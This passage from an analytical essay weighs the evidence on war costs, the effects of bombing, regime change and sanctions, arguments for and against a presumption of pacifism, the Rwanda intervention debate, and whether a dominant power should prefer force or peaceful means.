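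Spagat and van Weezel also checked whether non-violent deaths had increased more in the most violent parts of Iraq than elsewhere, and found no sign that they had. This test would detect deaths from local damage, such as a bombed waterworks that made people nearby ill, but not deaths from the collapse of a national health service, which would affect quiet provinces as well. They still think the true number of non-violent excess deaths in Iraq is probably above zero.

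Even violent deaths are hard to count. One survey estimated about 600,000 in Iraq between 2003 and 2006, and another estimated 151,000.

Costs of War's figure of 4.5 million deaths is a rough projection, and it is wrong to quote it as a count. The case against these wars holds without it, because about 900,000 violent deaths would be a terrible toll even if there had been no indirect deaths, such as those from disease. The evidence that war kills people indirectly is much stronger for very poor countries than for Iraq.

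### What officials expected Iraq to cost

In September 2002, Lawrence Lindsey, President Bush's chief economic adviser, said a war with Iraq might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. The White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, called this much too high and later suggested $50 billion to $60 billion. In January 2003, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, gave a figure of under $50 billion. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, told Congress shortly after the invasion that Iraq could pay for its own reconstruction fairly soon.

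By 2014, Congress had provided about $815 billion for the war, according to the Congressional Research Service, roughly 15 times Daniels's forecast and four times the top of Lindsey's range. Using a wider definition, the political scientist Neta Crawford estimated for Costs of War in 2023 that the wars in Iraq and Syria had cost about $1.8 trillion so far and would cost $2.9 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050.

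Some of the gap comes from differences in what people counted. The officials mostly expected a short war, and their forecasts left out decades of medical care. But expecting a short war was the main mistake, so this isn't much of an excuse.

A better forecast was possible at the time. In late 2002 the economist William Nordhaus published estimates of the cost of a war with Iraq, from about $100 billion if everything went well to $1.9 trillion over ten years if it went badly. More than half of the high figure came from higher oil prices and damage to the wider economy, which didn't turn out as he feared. But his pessimistic figure for the fighting and occupation, $640 billion, was far closer to the outcome than any the administration gave in public. He didn't know which scenario would happen, but he took the bad one seriously, as one would expect of a wise adviser.

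Savell concludes in *Reflecting on 25 Years of Forever Wars Post-9/11* that wars always cost far more than leaders say at the outset. She applies this lesson to the current war with Iran. The administration expected the war to be quick and fairly cheap, but researchers now think it would cost over $1 trillion even if it ended immediately.

Forecasts of a war's losses are sometimes too high. Before the Gulf War of 1991, which expelled the Iraqi army from Kuwait, many people predicted thousands of American deaths. Fewer than 150 Americans died in battle, the ground war lasted about 100 hours, and allies paid roughly $54 billion of the $61 billion bill. Leaders who want a war have a clear incentive to understate its losses and expense, which makes low forecasts more likely but not inevitable.

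### Does bombing defeat insurgents?

How often force works depends partly on what counts as its aim. The Gulf War had the limited aim of getting the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and it succeeded. The 2003 invasion removed Saddam Hussein within weeks, but it didn't produce the stable and friendly democracy that the United States also wanted. Jennifer Kavanagh and colleagues at the RAND Corporation looked at 145 American interventions between 1898 and 2016 in *Characteristics of Successful U.S. Military Interventions* (2019). They judged that the United States achieved most of its political objectives, but that its record worsened as those objectives became more ambitious.

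That is better than many critics of intervention would expect, but a success rate doesn't measure what force contributed, because some of the objectives might have been achieved without it. An intervention can also achieve its objective and still not be worth it. Comparing places within the same war makes it easier to isolate the effect of force. Two well-known studies have done this and found opposite effects.

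In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín studied American bombing in South Vietnam. American and South Vietnamese officials regularly answered many questions about each hamlet's security. A computer combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5, rounded it to the nearest whole number and converted it to a letter grade. Air force planners used the grades when choosing targets, and hamlets with worse grades were more likely to be bombed.

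The rounding created something close to an experiment. A hamlet with a score of 2.49 got a worse grade than one with 2.51, though the two were almost equally safe. Dell and Querubín reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just on either side of the cut-offs. These hamlets had been similar before they received their grades. Afterwards, the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, were more active in the hamlets that the rounding had made more likely to be bombed. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the probability that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with the 38% of hamlets in the sample that had one. Bombing also weakened local government and made people less likely to take part in non-communist civic groups.

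The design is unusually good because the rounding rule doesn't depend on which hamlets are likely to rebel. But it reveals the effect only in hamlets near a cut-off. It doesn't measure bombing's effect on supply lines or on the North Vietnamese government's willingness to negotiate.

Dell and Querubín also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. On one side the army relied on overwhelming firepower, while on the other the marines put more effort into protecting villages and winning support. The army's side had more insurgent attacks, and people there had worse attitudes toward the Americans. This evidence is weaker, since the army and the marines also differed in other ways.

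The political scientist Jason Lyall, in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. He paired 159 cases of a village being shelled with similar villages that weren't shelled, and compared the change in insurgent attacks. Attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others, although Lyall, like most people, had reason to expect an increase. Heavier destruction and more deaths didn't provoke retaliation either.

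Matching can only adjust for differences that the researcher has measured. If Russian gunners chose villages that insurgents were about to leave anyway, shelling would look more effective than it was. Lyall argues that much of the shelling had little to do with events in the village, since soldiers often fired at more or less arbitrary times and sometimes while drunk. This makes the comparison more believable, though still less so than one based on a rounding rule. He also measured attacks over months, so he couldn't rule out resentment that lasted for years.

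I would be tempted to trust only the better-designed study if both were about the same war, but they aren't.

 

In much of the countryside, the Viet Cong had a political organisation that could recruit people whose homes the Americans had bombed. The Chechen insurgents were fewer, more isolated and short of places to hide. Either fact might explain why the results differed, but two wars are too few to tell. It is fair to conclude that indiscriminate force sometimes suppresses an insurgency and sometimes feeds it, and that nobody can reliably predict which it will do. Neither result applies easily to precision weapons.

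The fall in attacks that Lyall found is also a success only by the Russian army's standards, since shelling can reduce attacks by killing or terrifying villagers. An agent that counted harm to the villagers would need much more than a 24% fall in attacks to justify the shelling.

### Governments imposed from outside

Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten's *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which a foreign power replaced a country's government. On the whole, the countries did not become more democratic. Replacing a dictator with a friendlier one made no difference. Holding elections and building new institutions usually wasn't enough either, and helped only in countries that were already fairly rich, were not deeply divided and had some experience of representative government.

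This explains why West Germany and Japan are misleading precedents for Iraq and Afghanistan. It also counts against plans to spread democracy by force, because the countries where great powers are tempted to intervene are mostly poor and divided.

A hegemon might overthrow a government to install an obedient one, whether or not it is democratic. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2021), a study of two centuries of regime changes, found that they don't reliably achieve this aim either. They made civil war more likely, made the new leader more likely to lose power violently, and didn't reduce the chance of later conflict between the intervening state and the target.

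Downes gives two reasons. The first is that an invasion can break up the defeated army, leaving thousands of armed men unemployed and resentful, as happened in Iraq. The second is that a leader installed by a foreign power has to please both that power and his own people, who usually want different things. He risks a revolt if he obeys the foreign power, but if he listens to his people, that power has gained little by installing him.

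The strongest objection to all such findings is that states don't choose where to use force at random. They may turn to it in the hardest cases, after everything else has failed, just as surgeons operate on people who are sicker than those who only get pills. A simple example shows how misleading the averages can then be. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
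| Force | 8 successes in 10 | 27 in 90 | 35% |
| Diplomacy | 54 successes in 90 | 1 in 10 | 55% |

Force achieves its aim more often than diplomacy in both easy disputes (80% against 60%) and hard ones (30% against 10%). Diplomacy has the better overall record only because governments mostly used it in easy disputes.

Selection can also make force look more effective than it is. Great powers tend to attack weak countries that they expect to beat, and a list of regime changes leaves out the attempts that failed to remove anyone. Downes and Monten try to correct for this by comparing countries that suffered regime change with similar ones that didn't. That helps, but an invader may have known things about a country that don't appear in any dataset. So there is good evidence that imposing a government usually disappoints, but much weaker evidence that something else would have worked better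 in the same countries.

### Are sanctions any better?

Sanctions are the alternative to force that scholars have studied most. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg assessed 204 attempts since the First World War in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). They scored each attempt from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an attempt as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By this standard, 34% succeeded. The rate was about half when the demand was modest, such as releasing a prisoner, and about 30% when the aim was to change the regime.

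The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases and accepted only five, which would put the success rate below 5%. Pape argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that his standard was too strict, since sanctions can contribute to an outcome without producing it alone. She has a point, but a hegemon wondering whether sanctions could replace force should worry more about Pape's 18 cases, because in those the sanctions apparently weren't enough.

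Sanctions also have a selection problem, which probably makes them look less effective than they are. Daniel Drezner pointed out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target which expects to give in has reason to do so when threatened, before the sanctions begin. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on stubborn targets. The same is true of military threats, so this selection effect doesn't show whether sanctions or force works better.

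Sanctions may cause a very large number of deaths. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health*, Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot compared death rates with and without sanctions in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions, those imposed without the United Nations, were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, with an interval of 368,000 to 761,000. Children under five made up about half of the deaths. American and economic sanctions had the clearest effect, and the researchers detected no effect from United Nations sanctions.

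They observed that this was several times the average of about 106,000 battle deaths a year. But the comparison is unfair because it counts all the deaths they attribute to sanctions but only the violent deaths from war. If each battle death came with four indirect ones, as Costs of War assumes, wars would have killed about 530,000 people a year, nearly the same as the sanctions total.

The estimate faces the same difficulty as estimates of indirect war deaths. Governments impose sanctions on countries already in trouble, often because of a coup, a civil war or a brutal ruler, and more people might have died there anyway. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to allow for this in several ways, including weighting the countries without sanctions to resemble those with them and checking whether death rates had begun to rise before the sanctions. These checks can't fully separate the effects of sanctions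 from those of a crisis, since both can begin in the same year and kill people by damaging hospitals and raising food prices.

Earlier research also differs from theirs on which sanctions do the harm. Jerg Gutmann, Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found in *Sanctioned to Death?* (2021) that United Nations sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American ones by 0.4 to 0.5. Both studies suggest that sanctions kill people, but they differ on whether United Nations sanctions do, so it is hard to put much faith in a figure as exact as 564,000.

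The most famous claim about the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, that they killed half a million children, was probably false. Many people believed it largely because of a 1999 survey carried out with the Iraqi government's help. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the results, since several surveys after his fall found no such surge in child deaths. Iraqis did suffer badly under the sanctions, but the case is another reason to be cautious about estimates of deaths from sanctions.

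The four-to-one ratio for war and the Lancet figure are open to similar doubts, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other just because it is inconvenient. If sanctions kill on anything like this scale, a hegemon can't assume that cutting off a country's banks is gentler than blockading its ports. The case would be better for peaceful means that don't work by making people suffer, such as trade, aid, mediation and promises of security, but there is no comparable evidence on how often these succeed.

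### The average and the spread

No one knows the average cost of a war. Coe and Dalton (2023) note that data exist on battle deaths and military spending, but there are no comprehensive data on deaths from famine and disease, injuries, economic disruption or war debts. Full estimates exist for only a few wars, and those wars are unlikely to be typical. Coe and Dalton therefore estimate an upper bound, taking the highest ratio of unmeasured to measured costs that the well-studied wars suggest and applying it to the others.

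The spread is enormous, even when one country is doing the fighting. Savell reports that American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, together with the operation that ousted President Maduro of Venezuela, cost $4.7 billion in a year. Crawford's figure for Iraq and Syria is about 600 times as much. (The bill for Venezuela may grow, since the first year of a regime change is usually the cheapest to misjudge.)

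When costs are this uneven, the average can be far higher than the typical cost. If nine interventions cost $5 billion each and a tenth costs $2.9 trillion, the average is almost $295 billion. A government could carry out several cheap operations in a row, conclude that force is cheap, and badly underestimate the cost of the next one. Deaths are just as uneven. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson counted the deaths from quarrels of every size between 1820 and 1945, from murders to world wars, and found that the two world wars accounted for about three-fifths of them.

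The evidence therefore supports a high average cost more firmly than a high cost in every case. The evidence on benefits is much less clear. Force can expel an army or remove a ruler, often quickly, but it has a poor record of producing the government or loyalty the victor wanted. A hegemon considering a strike has to judge whether the result will be more like the 1991 war to free Kuwait or the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the people with the most information misjudged.

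## Do certain costs and uncertain benefits justify a presumption against force?

If well-informed officials can't tell a cheap war from a ruinous one beforehand, it may be safer to start from a rule against war than to trust their judgement. That is roughly why Bryan Caplan, the economist who criticised the research on hawkish biases, calls himself a pacifist. He gives his argument in *The Common-Sense Case for Pacifism*, a blog post from 2010, and it has three premises:

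1. The immediate costs of war are terrible.
2. Its long-run benefits are highly uncertain.
3. A war is justified only if its long-run benefits are substantially greater than its short-run costs.

The figures on Iraq and Afghanistan support the premise about immediate costs. For illustration, Caplan values a life at $5 million, which makes 200,000 deaths as damaging as the loss of a trillion dollars. He accepts self-defence in principle, but argues that armies almost always endanger innocent bystanders, and do it so recklessly that a policeman who behaved the same way would go to jail.

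He allows that the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War may have brought decades of peace, but thinks the First World War only led to something worse. He also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that foreign policy experts are much surer of their predictions than they should be.

Caplan calls the last premise "mild deontology", the view that some acts are wrong even when they have better results, unless the benefit is large enough. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to murder a random person and use his organs to save five others. Caplan infers from this that a war must save more than five innocent lives for each one it takes, and says he would set the ratio much higher.

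He admits that some wars have had good results overall, but he concludes that pacifism is a sound rule in practice because nobody can reliably identify those wars in advance.

### Starting a war and defending against one

Robin Hanson takes a narrower view in a passage that Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Pragmatic Pacifism* (2011). He accepts that defence can be justified, but thinks starting a war could be justified only if the case for it is very strong. He argues that governments often have other motives for wanting a war, so both those considering one and those watching should worry that the stated reasons are excuses.

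Caplan thinks Hanson is too kind to defensive wars. In *Against "Defensive War"*, he argues that defenders often lose, can often win by waiting or by nonviolent resistance, and usually make the invader more brutal by fighting. He adds that foreign and native rulers often have similar policies in peacetime. He asks who could confidently say that Eastern Europeans should have begun an all-out guerrilla war against the Red Army after 1945. Partisans in the Baltic states did fight such a war for years and lost. But his point about similar policies fails in the cases people care about most. The Nazis murdered Poles and Jews on a huge scale whether or not their victims resisted.

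Hanson's rule is more plausible and suits a hegemon better. An agent that nobody can conquer will rarely have to fight for its own survival, so most of its wars will be ones it starts or joins to protect someone else. Many will be preventive wars. According to Surprising Ethics, a podcast, scholars have traditionally opposed such wars, but since 2001 many politicians in the United States and other Western countries have come to think they are often justified.

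The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a position close to Hanson's. It accepts self-defence and grants that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify force, but objects to treating that chance as a certainty. It would first ask how much more deterrence bombing Iran or North Korea would provide than cheaper means of persuasion.

### From uncertainty to restraint

Uncertainty about benefits is not by itself a reason for restraint. Suppose a war will kill 10,000 innocent people and is equally likely to save 40,000 or nobody. On average it saves 20,000, a net gain of 10,000 lives. A war that killed as many but was certain to save 20,000 would have the same expected gain, so someone who wants to save as many people as possible has no reason to prefer it. Someone who dislikes gambling could give extra weight to the worst outcome, but the worst outcome may come from staying out.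 Caplan seems to have noticed this, since a later version of his argument, quoted by the Libertarian Institute, refers to "expected" long-run benefits.

The argument therefore needs a further premise. Either governments tend to overestimate the benefits of war, or doing harm is worse than allowing it.

There is good evidence that national security officials are overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

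Suppose advisers are 90% sure that a war which kills 10,000 people will save 15,000. The expected number of lives saved is 0.9 × 15,000 = 13,500, so the war looks worthwhile. If the real chance is 60%, the expected number is only 9,000, and the war would be expected to take more lives than it saves.

The same correction applies to peaceful plans, so an official who is 90% sure that an embargo will work should probably be less sure. Friedman also found that officials were especially prone to false positives, or accepting claims that turned out to be false. This bias can favour war when the claim is that an enemy is building a weapon, and diplomacy when the claim is that talks are about to succeed.

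Even unbiased advisers will tend to overestimate the benefits of the wars that a government chooses. Imagine 100 proposed wars, each of which would kill 10,000 people and save 8,000. The advisers overestimate the number saved by 4,000 in half the cases and underestimate it by 4,000 in the other half. Fifty of the wars will then appear to save 12,000 people each, more than they would kill, so the government fights those fifty. Each causes a net loss of 2,000 lives, even though the advisers' errors averaged zero across all 100 proposals.

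James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Someone who picks the most promising of many peace plans can be disappointed in the same way. But the effect grows with the errors in the estimates, so it is a bigger problem for war if war's results are harder to predict than those of staying out. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to discount the promised benefits of war, but not to ignore them. A war that seemed likely to save 20 people for each one it killed could still be justified after a heavy discount.

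### Doing harm and allowing it

In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. In her view, he may drive on and leave one person elsewhere to die, but he may not reach the five by running over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the driver kills someone only in the second.

Suppose that a war is certain to kill 10,000 innocent people and to save 20,000 others. An agent who weighs all the deaths equally will fight it, but one who thinks killing is five times as bad as failing to save will fight only if the war saves more than 50,000. The outcomes in this example are certain, so this reason for restraint does not depend on uncertainty.

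Some philosophers reject the distinction between killing and letting die. James Rachels (1975) compared a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with one who finds his cousin drowning and gladly lets it happen. Both seem equally wicked. A reader of Econlib (2011) similarly objected that Caplan treats doing nothing as the default and demands a justification only for action. Rachels's example shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, but not that it always is, and most people would still tell Foot's driver to stop.

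Caplan's ratio is harder to defend than the distinction. The organ example shows that saving five people isn't enough to justify murder, but it doesn't show that saving six would be. It also involves using the victim's body, whereas civilians who die in an air raid on a barracks usually die as a side effect. Many people who condemn the surgeon would divert a runaway tram from five people towards one.

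Caplan accepts that killing people as a side effect differs from killing them intentionally, but thinks people exaggerate the difference when the victims are foreigners. Few would excuse the police for firebombing a block of flats to kill Charles Manson, or an adult for throwing a grenade into a full classroom to stop a bully. These are good objections to careless bombing, but they don't establish what ratio a government should use.

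The extra weight should also apply only to people the intervener kills. Caplan overlooks this when he discusses Warsaw. When a reader asked about the ghetto uprising, he replied that it led to another 150,000 to 200,000 civilian deaths, mostly at German hands. Those figures are for the citywide rising of 1944. The Jews who fought in the ghetto in 1943 knew that the Germans were already sending people from there to be killed, so they had little to gain from restraint. Even in 1944, the Germans did the killing. The deaths may show that the rising was unwise, but they shouldn't be given five times the weight in judging the Poles who took part.

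### Contingent pacifism

Contingent pacifism is a similar position in philosophy. It holds that a just war is possible in principle but that, as the world is now, wars almost never meet the conditions for being just. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that this view could be reasonable because the aims and conduct of states, especially large and powerful ones, may be so likely to be unjust that a person should refuse military service altogether.

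Larry May defends the view at length in *Contingent Pacifism* (2015), mainly because wars kill so many people, including many soldiers, who have done nothing to lose their right to life. In *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War* (2014), Saba Bazargan distinguishes pacifism based on the harm to innocent people from pacifism based on the limits of our knowledge. The second kind starts from the fact that unjust wars usually seem just to those who fight them. If most wars that seem just are unjust, then a new war seeming just is weak evidence that it is just.

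Caplan combines these two ideas but puts more weight on forecasting and less on rights. Even if a war were certain to save ten times as many people as it killed, May would still want to know whether the people it killed were liable to attack. Contingent pacifism depends on facts about actual wars and the people who judge them, so it might not apply to an agent who judged wars much better than any government has.

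### Does pacifism invite attack?

In *Bryan Caplan defends pacifism* (Marginal Revolution, 2011), the economist Tyler Cowen thought Caplan had ignored how aggressors would behave once they learned that their victims wouldn't fight. He called this a Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that past behaviour is a poor guide to a new policy's effects because people adapt to the policy. Cowen feared for Taiwan, Israel and the Baltic states, and thought Switzerland had done well by being ready to fight.

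The bargaining model supports him. In the earlier example, B could insist on at least a quarter of the territory because it would fight if offered less. If A knew that B would never fight, A could take the whole territory without a war.

Caplan replies that fighting back makes attacks riskier but also makes people angrier. If reprisals halve the share of hostile people who dare to attack but double the number who are hostile, the number of attacks will not change. This is a reasonable worry about bombing countries that shelter terrorists, but it is much less convincing about an army that stays behind its own border, because such an army gives outsiders little to be angry about.

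Tit-for-tat did best in tournaments of a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better by cooperating (Econlib, 2011). The strategy is to cooperate first and then copy whatever the other player did last. It counts against Caplan because it punishes aggression, but it fits Hanson's rule well because it never starts a fight. However, a single mistake can set two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other for a long time. This matters for real wars, in which Caplan observes that both sides usually believe the other started it.

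Cowen also argued that British pacifism might have worked out better in 1914, but probably not in 1939, so governments should decide case by case. Caplan answers in *Cowen Contra Pacifism* that they seldom know which case they are in. A government that claims to face a merciless aggressor may be exaggerating a minor annoyance or hiding its own provocations, or it may be the aggressor itself. Even when the danger is real, the aggressor may have limited demands, or a worse aggressor may be ready to exploit the first one's defeat.

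In *Historical Counter-Factuals and Political Philosophy*, Caplan claims that deciding case by case is sure to beat pacifism only with perfect foresight, and that a simple rule often does better in practice. A reader of Econlib (2011) thought judicious force would have worked in 1914 as well as in 1939. Perhaps it would, but a government can use force judiciously only if it has the judgement Caplan doubts it has.

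### Rwanda in 1994

People can also die when other countries stay at peace. The theologian Nigel Biggar says that outside countries' staying at peace in 1994 did not bring peace to Rwanda's Tutsi. On 6 April, someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane, killing him, and the massacres began within hours. Over three months, extremists from the Hutu majority and their followers killed between 500,000 and 800,000 people, mostly Tutsi, while the United Nations let its peacekeeping force shrink from about 2,500 to 450.

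The force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, said he could have prevented most of the killing with enough troops and the right mandate. Feil (1998), in *Preventing Genocide*, examined this claim with a panel of senior officers. He concluded that 5,000 modern troops, arriving between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly altered the outcome by stopping the violence in the capital and keeping it from spreading to the countryside.

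Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* (2001), thinks this was never possible. He reckons that about half of the 500,000 Tutsi who died had been killed before the end of the third week, and that President Clinton couldn't have known about a nationwide genocide until around 20 April. A suitable American force of 13,500 troops would have weighed about 26,550 tons with its equipment, and flying it into landlocked Rwanda at 800 tons a day would have taken 33 days. Kuperman concludes that a full intervention could have saved at most 125,000 of the victims, or a quarter. *Bill Clinton May Be Sorry, but the President Made the Right Choice*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, put the number of troops needed higher, at 38,000 or more.

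The historian Alison Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replied that American officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal programme were taking over the government. She also accused Kuperman of exaggerating the speed of the killing. In her view, the peacekeepers and the European troops who came to evacuate foreigners could have deterred much of it. She pointed out that the organisers twice called off attacks on hundreds of Tutsi at a hotel in the capital after angry telephone calls from foreign governments.

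Kuperman has the stronger argument about speed, since Des Forges's own book says the perpetrators had killed hundreds of thousands of Tutsi within two weeks. He also notes that an article she published on 17 April didn't raise the possibility of genocide. But officials could have seen that something terrible was happening without being certain it was genocide.

The effect of a small, early response is harder to judge. Kuperman observes that the massacres continued for three months despite repeated condemnation, and what worked at one hotel full of foreign contacts might have failed in the villages. But Human Rights Watch found that the organisers used the first two weeks of inaction to persuade waverers that the world would let them succeed. A calculation based on troops and tonnage leaves out the people who might have refused to join in if the world had reacted sooner.

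Even Kuperman's estimate is enough to defeat a strong presumption against force. An intervention that saved 125,000 people could have killed nearly 25,000 bystanders and still met Caplan's ratio. With only an even chance of success, the limit would have been about 12,500. Troops sent to protect refugees would probably have killed far fewer than that. Kuperman himself says the limits of intervention would not have excused doing nothing.

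The long-run effects of intervening in Rwanda were uncertain, but so were those of staying out. Extremists fled among the refugees, took over the camps in Zaire and began to plan their return. Rwanda invaded in 1996 to break up the camps, and the wars that followed in what became the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among the deadliest since 1945. The genocide itself ended largely through force, when the Tutsi-led rebels won the civil war.

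### What better foresight changes

Caplan concedes that an omniscient government could decide each case on its merits, but it doesn't take omniscience to do better than his rule. Imagine 100 proposed wars, of which ten would each save 50,000 lives on balance and 90 would each cost 20,000. (The numbers are invented.)

| Judgement | Good wars fought | Bad wars fought | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
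| Never fights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 8 | 36 | −320,000 |
| Better | 8 | 9 | 220,000 |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 500,000 |

A ruler with poor judgement should follow Caplan's rule. But anyone who can recognise eight of the good wars will do better than the rule, making fewer than 20 mistakes. The better judge also fights only 17 wars instead of 44, so improved foresight makes war rarer while weakening the case for never fighting. More than half of those 17 wars are still mistakes, which is a good reason to presume against any proposed war unless the evidence for it is strong.

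An agent can become wiser without getting better at predicting which wars will turn out well. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' assessments. But an official who learns to say 60% instead of 90% has only become more honest about his ignorance. He is no better at telling a good war from a bad one, and he should be more reluctant to fight than before. Only an agent that can tell them apart has reason to relax the presumption against force.

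If killing is worse than letting die, though, some restraint is still justified even if the forecasts are accurate. A war that kills 10,000 innocent people to save 60,000 meets Caplan's ratio, but one that kills 20,000 to save 70,000 doesn't, although both save a net 50,000 lives. A hegemon that knew these numbers exactly would still have to decide whether to accept the ratio.

Foresight also makes it possible to act before a war is necessary. Three months before the Rwandan genocide, a CIA study described three scenarios, in one of which half a million people died. Kuperman says that analysts routinely include a worst case. But even a 10% chance of 500,000 deaths is 50,000 expected deaths, which would have justified considerable effort at prevention. Kuperman thinks diplomacy offered the best hope, including incentives for gradual reform and a safe exit for rulers who gave up power. Someone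 who saw the danger in January could have tried this, or reinforced the peacekeepers while the peace agreement still held. By late April, the only option likely to save many people was a large military intervention.

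## Does overwhelming power make peaceful means more or less attractive?

Overwhelming power makes military force safer and more likely to succeed, but it also gives peaceful offers more weight. A country that produces about a quarter of the world's output can offer to open its market, cancel debts or guarantee a border, and few governments will ignore that. Defense Priorities' *Grand strategy* (2025), an explainer from a think tank that favours fewer American interventions, argues that a state with a vast military advantage probably also has plenty of diplomatic and economic means to reach an acceptable deal.

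### Comparing force with peaceful means

A simple rule shows how these effects combine. Let *B* be the value of some aim. Force achieves it with probability *p*, and costs the hegemon *h* and everyone else *o*. Peaceful means achieve it with probability *q* and cost *k*. The hegemon gives other people's losses a weight *w*, which is 0 if it ignores them and 1 if it counts them like its own. Force is then worth *pB* − *h* − *wo*, and peaceful means are worth *qB* − *k*, so force is better only if

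(*p* − *q*)*B* > *h* + *wo* − *k*.

The left side is the benefit of a better chance of success, and the right side is the extra cost of using force.

Suppose *B* = 100, *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.7, *h* = 2, *o* = 40 and *k* = 5. (These numbers are invented.) The left side is 0.2 × 100 = 20. For an impartial agent, with *w* = 1, the right side is 2 + 40 − 5 = 37, so the agent chooses peace. For a selfish agent, with *w* = 0, the right side is 2 − 5 = −3, so the agent chooses force. The selfish agent would choose force even if diplomacy were slightly more likely to work, because a quick victory harms it less than a long negotiation. The choice switches at *w* = 0.575, so a hegemon doesn't have to be fully impartial to choose peace here, but it must count a foreigner's loss as more than half as bad as its own.

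If *q* falls to 0.3, the left side rises to 60 and the impartial agent also chooses force. The agent is indifferent when *q* is 0.53.

The next table compares an ordinary state with a hegemon. The values of *B*, *o* and *k* stay the same throughout.

| | *p* | *q* | *h* | Benefit of force | Extra cost if selfish | Extra cost if impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 65 |
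| Hegemon whose offers work no better | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 40 | −3 | 37 |
| Hegemon whose offers work better | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2 | 20 | −3 | 37 |

The ordinary state chooses peace whether it is selfish or impartial. Once dominant, the selfish state always chooses force. The impartial state narrowly chooses force if its offers work no better than before, but it chooses peace if they succeed 70% of the time. So a wise hegemon's choice depends largely on whether its power makes peaceful means more effective.

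*B* has to include what the aim is worth to everyone the agent cares about. Taking a province may be worth 100 to a selfish hegemon and nothing to an impartial one, because the people who lose the province lose as much as the hegemon gains.

The rule also treats the choice as final, but a hegemon can often try peaceful means first and fight if they fail. For the impartial agent when *q* is only 0.3, fighting at once is worth 90 − 42 = 48, while trying peace first is worth 30 − 5 + 0.7 × 48 = 58.6 if waiting does no harm. In this example, even a 10% chance of success would justify the attempt. Waiting does do harm in a case like Rwanda, but a hegemon can usually wait more safely than a state with a rival catching up. However, if everyone knows that war will follow a refusal, the offer is coercive.

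### Did unrivalled power bring peace?

According to the rule, a state that cares mostly about itself should fight more readily once it has no rival. The closest thing to a test is the period after 1991, when the collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only great power. Scholars call such a world unipolar.

The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world dominated by the United States would be peaceful. Great powers have often fought because they disagreed about which of them was stronger, and the American lead was too big for such disagreement. No other state could expect to win a war against the United States, so none would base its policy on fighting one. The lesser powers would also compete less with each other, since American protection meant that countries such as Germany and Japan didn't need to arm against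 their neighbours. Wohlforth's main evidence was that, in his view, no leading state in modern history had been so far ahead in economic, military and technological strength at once.

Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended, or 59% of the time. By his count, great powers had spent 18% of their time at war when there were several of them, and 16% during the Cold War. He attributed the increase to conflicts with small states that don't want to accommodate the hegemon. During the Cold War, these states could turn to the other superpower for protection. Afterwards they tried to improve their position by themselves, for example by seeking nuclear weapons, which brought them into conflict with the United States. The United States could avoid these conflicts by withdrawing from a region, but then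 it would no longer restrain the states there from fighting each other.

In a reply published by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Wohlforth called the article brilliant and accepted that his argument about conflict between major powers had been incomplete. In a review of Monteiro's later book, he treated the United States' strong tendency to use force since the Soviet collapse as a fact to be explained.

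Monteiro's 59% comes from four wars fought by one country, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and 11 of the 13 years of war followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also measures how much of the time the hegemon was at war, not how many people died. But the absence of war between great powers is weak evidence for Wohlforth's side, since such a war is impossible when there is only one great power. Great powers had also avoided major wars with each other since 1945, long before the world was unipolar, and Defense Priorities thinks nuclear weapons probably played the key role in keeping the Cold War from becoming a direct war between the superpowers.

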